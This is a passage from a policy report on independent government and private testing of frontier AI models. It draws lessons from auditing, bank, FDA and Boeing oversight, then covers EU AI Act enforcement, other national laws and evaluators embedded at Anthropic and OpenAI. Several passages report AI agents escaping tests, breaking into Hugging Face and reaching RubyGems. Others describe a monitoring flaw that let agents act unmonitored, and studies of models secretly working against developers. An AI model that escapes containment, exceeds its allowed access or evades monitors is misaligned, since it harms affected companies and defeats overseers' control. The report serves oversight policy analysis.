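Alternation helped to reveal these differences and saved paperwork, but it made supervision more lenient overall than when banks faced both supervisors in every period. If the British and American institutes alternated in the same way, each would miss half of the new models, and some models might be on sale for months before the stricter institute tested a successor. It would be better for both institutes to test every important model and write down their conclusions before comparing them.

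Banks could also escape a strict supervisor by changing their legal form. The mortgage lender Countrywide did this in 2007, after its supervisors began to question its property valuations and some of its loans. AI developers can do something similar by choosing which country's institute sees a model first, or whether any does.

### Drug reviews paid for by company fees

A drug company needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new medicine. By the early 1990s the agency was short of staff and reviews were slow. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies for reviewing their applications, and in return the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions. The usual targets are now ten months for an ordinary application and six for a priority one.

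Drug companies' fees paid for hundreds of extra FDA staff. In 2002 Congress's General Accounting Office reported that the median approval time for ordinary new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Fees now cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs.

Taxes might have achieved the same result. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) found that approvals became faster as the FDA gained staff, and that it made little difference where the money came from. The advantage of fees was political, since Congress was willing to let companies pay for reviewers it had not funded itself.

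A drug company has much less influence over the FDA than a bond issuer has over a rating agency. It cannot choose its reviewer or apply to a competing American agency, and it owes the fee whether or not the drug is approved. But the industry has some influence over how the FDA works. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its new performance targets with the companies beforehand. For the first ten years, the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale.

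The target dates may have made some decisions worse. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched together in the weeks before the deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a severe safety warning.

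These estimates are very uncertain because companies withdraw few drugs. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, and FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal. The pattern might also arise because drugs with difficult applications take longer to review and cause more problems afterwards. But the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which had taken even longer, so slow review alone does not explain the pattern well. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues, again linked last-minute approvals to later safety problems and suggested that deadlines cut short the final discussions.

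None of this shows that the fees did more harm than good. According to the General Accounting Office, companies withdrew 3.5% of the drugs approved in the eight years after the fees began, compared with 3.1% in the eight years before, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Faster approval also gets useful medicines to patients sooner. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster reviews had saved at least 140,000 years of life and caused the loss of at most 56,000.

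AI testers could take fees from developers without accepting deadlines like the FDA's. If five developers equally shared the $100 million a year that Jay Obernolte thinks the American centre will need, each would pay $20 million. The law could set the fee by a fixed formula and let the agency decide how long testing takes. Executive Order 14409 instead sets a 30-day limit and provides no new money. Running late also matters more for AI testers, because a developer can release its model before testing is finished, while a drug stays off the market if the FDA misses its target.

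### Boeing employees working for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part. For decades it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the work on its behalf. Under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected, managed and paid these employees. By the time the 737 MAX entered service, an FAA office with about 45 staff was supervising about 1,500 of them.

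Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. In each crash, false readings from that sensor set off the software repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

The House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, although some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency knew. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

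The FAA had also delegated more of the work over time. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency initially delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA could still question the design, but it no longer followed the work closely enough to know what to ask. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, and although the FAA's test pilots knew, key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not.

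A regulator can get a decision wrong even when it makes the final decision itself, if the company controls the information it relies on. The FAA decided how much training pilots needed, and it allowed Boeing to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff responsible for that decision. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

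Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and give them advisers at the agency. Managers who interfere with these employees face civil penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also review the safety assumptions behind a critical new design feature before it delegates the work.

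The law helped, but Boeing still employs the people who check its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation had made interference and retaliation less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume some final checks on individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and the FAA issue certificates in alternate weeks, so the FAA can compare Boeing's checks with its own, much as the banking data allowed researchers to compare two supervisors.

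Unlike the Boeing employees, evaluators embedded in AI companies should not be employed by the company whose work they check. A government tester that mostly reviews a developer's own results is in a position closer to the FAA's. Relying on those results can save a lot of work, but the tester needs enough staff who run tests themselves to notice when a result is missing or looks wrong.

### Which features mattered?

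The arrangements differed in who chose the tester, who paid and whether anyone checked the work.

| Arrangement | Who chose the tester | Who paid | Who checked the tester's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central pool | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| Issuer-pays credit ratings | The issuer | The issuer | Mainly investors, when bonds defaulted |
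| Alternating bank examiners | A fixed schedule | Largely the banks, through compulsory charges | The other supervisor, at the next examination |
| Drug reviews | The FDA | Companies and taxpayers | Outside advisers, for some drugs |
| Boeing before 2020 | Boeing | Boeing | An FAA office of about 45 people |

Control over who does the testing seems to matter more than where the money comes from. Banks and drug companies pay much of the cost of their own supervision, but they cannot withhold the money from an examiner who gives them bad news. Bond raters, and auditors under Gujarat's old system, could lose customers by being honest. A compulsory fee at a fixed rate is therefore much safer than a fee that a company can take elsewhere, even if the same company pays both.

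A tester nobody can dismiss may still be lazy or take bribes, and random re-checks help guard against this. Duflo and colleagues found tentative signs that the checks worked on their own. Auditors at plants under the old system became more accurate after the colleges re-measured one of their clients, although nothing else about their incentives had changed.

Rotating testers is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors did little while plants chose each new one. Alternating between bank supervisors was more useful because a schedule determined which one examined a bank, but it mainly exposed lenient supervision rather than correcting it. American law does not require public companies to change audit firms, though three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission recommended such a requirement to Congress before the accounting reforms of 2002.

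An agency also needs its own experts, whichever of these arrangements it uses. The FDA's reviews became faster when it hired more reviewers, poorly staffed state supervisors were more lenient, and the FAA lost track of an important design change. Random assignment would not have helped the FAA much if nobody it could have assigned understood MCAS.

### How far do the comparisons hold?

The Gujarat experiment worked partly because everyone agreed on what to measure. An auditor and a college could put the same kind of instrument in the same chimney, and the law set the limit at 150 milligrams of dust and soot per cubic metre. If their readings repeatedly differed in the same direction, somebody was probably cheating. But two honest AI testers can get different results because one is better at drawing out a model's abilities. A single large gap between them would prove little. A tester whose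 results were lower than everyone else's across many models would deserve an investigation.

Under aviation standards that engineers have refined over decades, a failure that would destroy a large airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The 737 MAX shows that a company can still defeat such a standard by making poor assumptions, but investigators could at least identify which assumption was wrong. AI has no equivalent figure for how often a model may help with a weapon or attack the wrong target. Kalkar and colleagues write that evaluation methods are still maturing and that American states and the federal government have not agreed on common criteria for independent verification.

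Some AI tests would be easy for a second team to check, much like a chimney reading. Zero Energy, for example, has a clear pass or fail. Judging whether a model's advice would help a novice make a pathogen is more like rating a bank's management, where examiners using the same rules disagreed most. Re-checks and random assignment should work best for tests with clear results. For tests that rely on judgement, it may be more useful to have several teams assess the model separately and publish their disagreements.

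AI models also change faster than factories or aircraft designs. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. In Gujarat, a re-check ten days later was usually soon enough. An AI re-check might have to use a saved copy of the exact version the first team tested, and the developer would have to keep that copy available.

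Mistakes in AI testing are also harder to discover afterwards. Bonds default and banks fail often enough for researchers to tell which assessors were too lenient. Suppose an AI tester wrongly clears ten models, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in its first year. There is about a 90% chance that no disaster happens that year and the tester's record looks perfect. AI testers may never learn from events that they were wrong, so they need re-checks even more than pollution auditors do.

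The small number of developers makes some reforms harder and others easier. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 firms audited the plants. If only three organisations can test a frontier model properly, a developer can stay on good terms with all of them, and assigning them at random loses much of its value. Each tester would also need time to learn how a developer's systems work, so assignments might have to last for several models. But with only a few dozen important models a year, a government could re-check every one instead of a fifth.

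The largest difference is that an AI developer can usually refuse to be tested. A drug or an airliner cannot go on sale in the United States without approval, and a bank cannot turn its examiners away. Even in Gujarat, where a plant that submitted no audit risked closure, about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a typical year. The new rules made the auditors more honest but did not noticeably increase the number of plants that submitted audits. Assigning testers at random would achieve even less for AI if developers could reject the ones they were assigned.

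## Can the law compel companies to submit to government tests?

Of the three main government testers, only the European Commission can legally force a developer to hand over a model. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand access, through its AI Office, to general-purpose models covered by the EU's AI Act and to fine companies that refuse. A law can stop a developer from deciding whether, when and how deeply a government tests its model.

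Laws differ in how much they compel. A reporting duty only makes a company tell officials what it found in its own tests. A power to evaluate lets officials run their own tests when they see a reason to. A release ban keeps a model off the market until somebody has assessed it. The EU has a reporting duty and a power to evaluate, but a developer can release a model there that no government has tested.

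### From a request for documents to a fine

The European Commission normally starts by requesting documents. Article 91 of the Act lets it ask for the technical records that developers must keep, and for anything else it needs to check that they are obeying the law. Each request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can do this only if the documents were not enough to check compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers such as help with major cyberattacks or biological weapons. A formal alert from the Act's scientific panel would be an obvious reason to investigate, but the office doesn't have to wait for one. The panel has 60 independent experts, according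 to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

Article 92 mentions access through an API and to source code, but the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) go much further. As in the draft that the Future of Life Institute welcomed, the Commission can demand the weights and every other kind of access that the company's own employees have. It can also inspect and change the model's internal state while the model runs, set a minimum speed so that the company can't provide a connection too slow to use, and make the company switch off logs that would reveal the testers' questions.

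The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. The developer can object to an expert but has no say in choosing one. No rule specifically covers offers of future jobs, though every expert must declare their interests.

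*Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can order a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if it already has evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

*Article 101* sets the European Commission's maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, about 11 days' sales, for refusing access. Some companies might accept that fine to hide a very bad result. A one-year ban from the EU market would cost the same developer more. If it made a fifth of its sales there, it would lose €4 billion in revenue.

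### What the Act leaves to developers

Most testing under the Act is still the developer's job. According to the European Commission, providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building one.

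A code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, while Meta declined to when it came out. Signatories promise to have qualified outsiders test their models as well, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The developer chooses the outside evaluators. The Act itself requires only that the developer evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, although Commissioner Virkkunen has described outside testing as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

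An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), complains that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. It calls on the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about their evaluation results and how much computing power they use. A developer that understated its computing power could escape the strictest rules.

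### What the Commission has done so far

By early December 2026 the Commission had publicly used only its power to request information. It sent the first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which can't be right because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on the 26th. The 29th is probably the day Virkkunen confirmed them.

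Some of the requests went to developers of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, says the letters were headed "Simple request for information". That heading could matter in a dispute because, according to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request when the AI Office is supervising AI systems rather than models. For models, Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from other requests, and it requires the developer to supply the information. Nobody has had to settle the point because the companies replied, according to ECO.

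The Commission took a firmer tone in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had by then failed to file a report the Act required about a May incident in which its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

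In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews report. On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen then said that opening investigations was still possible, so "investigating" probably overstated how far the Commission had got. There is no public record of the Commission demanding access to a model, ordering a corrective measure or imposing a fine.

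Virkkunen also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Compulsory questions can't make a company disclose what it doesn't know. The threat of a fine for misleading answers can raise *r* in the earlier calculation, the share of detected hazards that a developer reports. Raising *d*, the share of hazards detected, requires better testing of the model, and the Commission has not yet shown that it can do this.

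The slow start is partly deliberate. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls informal technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough. Four months is also a short time to build a legal case against a large company. But several of the incidents happened before the powers took effect, and in November the Commission was still asking how many there had been.

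### Can the Commission test a model before release?

Government testers most want to examine a model before release, when a warning can still prevent harm, but it is unclear whether the EU's power applies then. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the developer's duties to evaluate its model and report incidents also depend on the model being on the market. On that reading, a company could legally refuse to let the Commission test an unreleased model.

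The Commission takes a broader view, and told Soares that developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. But an official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the powers applied to models still in testing.

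The Commission has some support for its view. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the research exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test stops being a laboratory exercise once the model attacks a real company. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market in an emergency also suggests that it expects to act before some releases.

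A court may eventually have to decide. Until then, the EU's legal right to access models is most secure after their release, while UK AISI, which has no legal power to demand access, regularly tests models before release.

### China, the United States and Britain

China does make companies wait. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, a company offering the public a service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The company does much of the assessment itself or hires someone to do it, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews the result. By the end of 2024, companies had registered 302 services.

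Officials also test the models themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that they were giving batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. An employee of another company said a team had worked in its conference room. The employee said the model had failed at first for unclear reasons and had taken months to pass.

These tests mainly measure whether a chatbot says things the government forbids. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones. Such a test reveals little about what the model could do for a skilled attacker who had removed its safeguards. China's rules show that a state can make testing a condition of release for hundreds of services, but they are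 weak evidence about testing whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks.

The United States briefly required AI developers to report to the government. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their own safety tests. The duty applied during development, whether or not the model was released. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finished it. Because the duty rested on an executive order, the next president could easily remove it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

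Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a stronger system in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and routinely do secret work. A developer would have to take part before deploying any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would have to supply its code, training data and weights on request. The penalty for not complying would be at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could still deploy a model that did badly in the tests. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

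Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democratic control of the next Congress improves the chances of a new version, though President Trump could veto it.

Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July included a weaker version of the commitment. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and separate the institute from his department. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration.

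| Law or proposal | What it compels | Does it apply before release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Information, access for testing, corrective measures | Disputed | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| China's Interim Measures | A security assessment and registration | Yes, for public services | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | Reports on training and the developer's own tests | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
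| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Taking part in government tests | Yes | Not passed |
| UK plans | Compliance with existing testing agreements | Probably | No law |

### Would compulsion damage cooperation?

Legal compulsion could damage the informal relations with developers that UK AISI values. An engineer who now mentions in conversation that a model behaves oddly might keep quiet if an incomplete answer could lead to a fine, and the company's lawyers would probably want to attend the meetings.

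Under voluntary testing, the developers with the most to hide can stay out. Suppose five developers each release 20 models, and 20 of the 100 models are hazardous. Four careful developers have three hazardous models each, and a careless one has eight. If only the careful developers volunteer, and their cooperation lets testers detect 80% of the hazardous models they test, the testers find 9.6 of the 20 on average. A compulsory scheme covering all five developers would find more if it detected more than 48%. If each developer had four hazardous models, it would need to detect more than 64%. Compulsory testing can therefore find more hazards even if developers cooperate considerably less, but it helps less if every developer already takes part, as the five large American ones do in the United States.

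European experience before August also suggests that some companies are more willing to give access than others. In May 2026 OpenAI was offering the Commission access, while talks with Anthropic had not got that far, according to a briefing by Regnier that KFGO reported. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* adds that the EU had not decided which of its bodies would get the access OpenAI was offering. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, Agence Europe reported.

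A government could keep some of the informality by separating testing from enforcement. American air accident investigators, for example, work for a different agency than the regulators who issue penalties. The AI Office handles both testing and enforcement. Its preference for talking first may preserve some trust, but developers know that what they say could be used in a case against them.

### Delay, leaks and lack of expertise

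Compulsory tests could also delay useful products. This is a fair objection to banning a model's release until it passes. Such a ban can work badly, as it did for the Chinese company that needed months to pass. The objection is weaker against the EU's system, where a model can stay on sale while officials test it. A government that wanted to finish testing before release could prepare its tests while the model was still in training, since the Act already requires companies to give early notice.

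The law may be too slow for the technology. If a company refuses access, the Commission has to gather evidence, send preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply. The company can then challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. By the time the process ends, the company may have replaced the model. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that providers could say they had shut down the model and were using another. Compulsion works better if the right to test also covers the company's next model, because the company then gains little by refusing.

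Developers' fear that their weights will be stolen is a weaker objection to the European rules, because the rules don't require them to hand over a copy. Officials can ask to examine the weights on the developer's own machines, which gives them most of the scientific benefit of having a copy. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the test, and appointed experts must have proper security.

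The power to switch off logging is harder to defend on security grounds. Switching it off keeps the testers' questions from the developer, but the developer might also need the logs to notice a tester copying the weights. An independent security firm could keep the logs sealed and open them only if somebody suspected a theft. This compromise seems possible because the rules allow the Commission to disable logging only as far as the evaluation requires.

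Legal power is also of little use to an agency that doesn't know what to ask for. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, told Soares that the AI Office still needed resources and technical expertise. The Office can call on the scientific panel, and its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, is meant to support testing. But the independence rules could make it harder to appoint experts who have recently worked for a developer. Officials could build expertise by testing models, but that requires funding for staff, which legal powers alone don't provide.

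### Models that a government can't reach

The EU's threat to close its market puts little pressure on a company that doesn't offer the model there. No European law based on sales in Europe would have applied to Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic kept it within the United States, and a similar British law would not have helped UK AISI. Members of the European Parliament were already worried about American control over access to frontier models when they questioned an Anthropic staff member in July, according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

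The US government could also forbid the access that the EU requires. If it again barred foreign nationals from using a model, the developer could not give European Commission staff access without breaking US law. The company would probably withdraw the model from Europe until the US and the EU resolved the conflict. Withdrawal would prevent some misuse by European customers, but Europeans would still be exposed to attacks launched with the model from elsewhere.

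Europe still has considerable leverage over ordinary commercial models, because few developers will want to give up so many customers. But only the United States could reliably compel the five large American developers to submit every model, including those they never sell abroad.

Models used only inside a company are a related problem. The agents that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased research model, and a developer may use such a model for months to write code or train its successor. An introductory passage in the AI Act exempts some purely internal uses of models, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Introductory passages guide interpretation but don't create duties by themselves, so a developer could contest whether the obligations cover a model it uses only internally.

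Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring companies to accept tests once a training run reaches a set size, the kind of threshold the American reporting duty used, or once staff first use a model. Either rule would also cover experimental models that never become products, so an agency would have to concentrate on the most capable ones. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill applies to deployment, which leaves room for argument about whether it covers private use.

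### Which conditions of independence does compulsion secure?

Compulsion strengthens access and continuity the most of the six conditions of independence. The European Commission states in writing what its testers need, and the developer must supply it. The Commission has the same right over the developer's next model, however damaging the last report was, as long as the company sells that model in the EU. The tester's choice of what to examine is nearly as secure, though the AI Office must have one of the Act's two grounds and may have to wait until the model is released.

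The agency gains more control over its testing methods because the developer no longer negotiates the terms, though a weak agency may still choose to rely on the developer's own tests. The developer can comment on preliminary findings but not rewrite them.

Publication of test results is only partly protected. Developers can claim that information is confidential, but in formal proceedings the Commission decides whether to accept the claim, and it can disclose the material over the developer's objection after at least a week's notice. However, the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish its test results, so it could withhold unfavourable ones for political reasons.

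Requiring companies to submit to tests doesn't give the tester money and staff that a developer can't withdraw, which is the sixth condition. The EU pays for the AI Office from public funds, which protects the office from the companies, but the Act doesn't guarantee it enough money to use the access it can demand. Congress could likewise pass the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and then give the Department of Energy too little money to run the tests.

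## Can a government use private testers without losing independence?

A government without enough testers of its own could leave the testing to private organisations and supervise them. Developers could pay for the testing, and the state would need only enough staff to approve the testers and check their work. The testers' independence would depend on who selects them, who pays them, who can dismiss them and who sees their full findings.

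### Evaluators inside the companies

METR was the first outside group to work as an embedded evaluator. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine its monitoring, in a pilot separate from their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes one flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored.

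OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the two groups could not independently reveal that it had done so. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting evaluators continuously, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to two unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would have barred evaluators embedded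 at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this account did not match all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what was removed.

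Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio's own rules bar a developer from removing a result for being unfavourable, so the terms it has accepted could conflict with them. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

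Anthropic chose all of these evaluators and will pay one of them directly, and no law requires it to keep them. Its first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, which has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter on embedding rules out evaluators that do other significant business with the developer.

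The choice also fits poorly with Anthropic's own standards. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists Anthropic's four requirements for evaluators. One is independence, which means owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture, with yearly revenue of about $70 billion, could easily survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the managers of the joint business group might find the loss harder to accept.

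Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Its biggest flaw is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, their work is much narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

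- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
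- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how a company can limit a report without having a veto over it. OpenAI cannot redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

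Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, the remaining staff have a reason to be careful, and that could limit the candid conversations that are one of the main benefits of working inside a company.

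thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised, and that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Nor does either company's scheme give a government a role in choosing the evaluators or a right to their full reports. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. It would send serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if the board fails to act.

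### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits by law. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

The auditor must be competent and financially independent of frontier developers, but no agency approves auditors in advance. The law requires each developer to "annually retain a third party", so the company under audit chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. Financial independence therefore can't rule out audit fees, but it might rule out owning shares in the developer or having other business with it. Illinois will also have to decide whether a firm qualifies if it earns most of its income from auditing one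 developer.

The audit checks whether the developer complies with the law, which requires it, among other things, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor could find that a developer had fully followed a weak framework. Leading developers also release a new model about every two months, according to a tracker that Kalkar and colleagues cite, so one yearly audit might have to cover six models.

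Still, a developer covered by the law can't simply decline an audit, though it can decline to host an embedded evaluator. The prospect of compulsory audits has also encouraged work on secure access. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. If that method works for frontier models, a tester could reuse secret questions without revealing them to the developer.

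### Approved testers in California, Connecticut and Congress

Other laws regulate the testers. California passed SB 813 in September 2026, becoming the first state with a framework for classifying and regulating independent verification organizations (IVOs). Its Government Operations Agency will approve organisations that demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but developers don't have to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, though registration won't show how good their work is.

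Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, created a pilot under which the state can approve up to five IVOs. Using one is voluntary, but a company whose system passes can offer the result as supporting evidence if somebody sues it. This is a sensible way to attract volunteers, but it could also lead companies to look for the most lenient IVO, because a pass from any of them would help in court.

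The federal FRONTIER AI Act, which Freedman and Hadfield support, would make assessments compulsory. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It came out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Large developers would need an assessment every six months from an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

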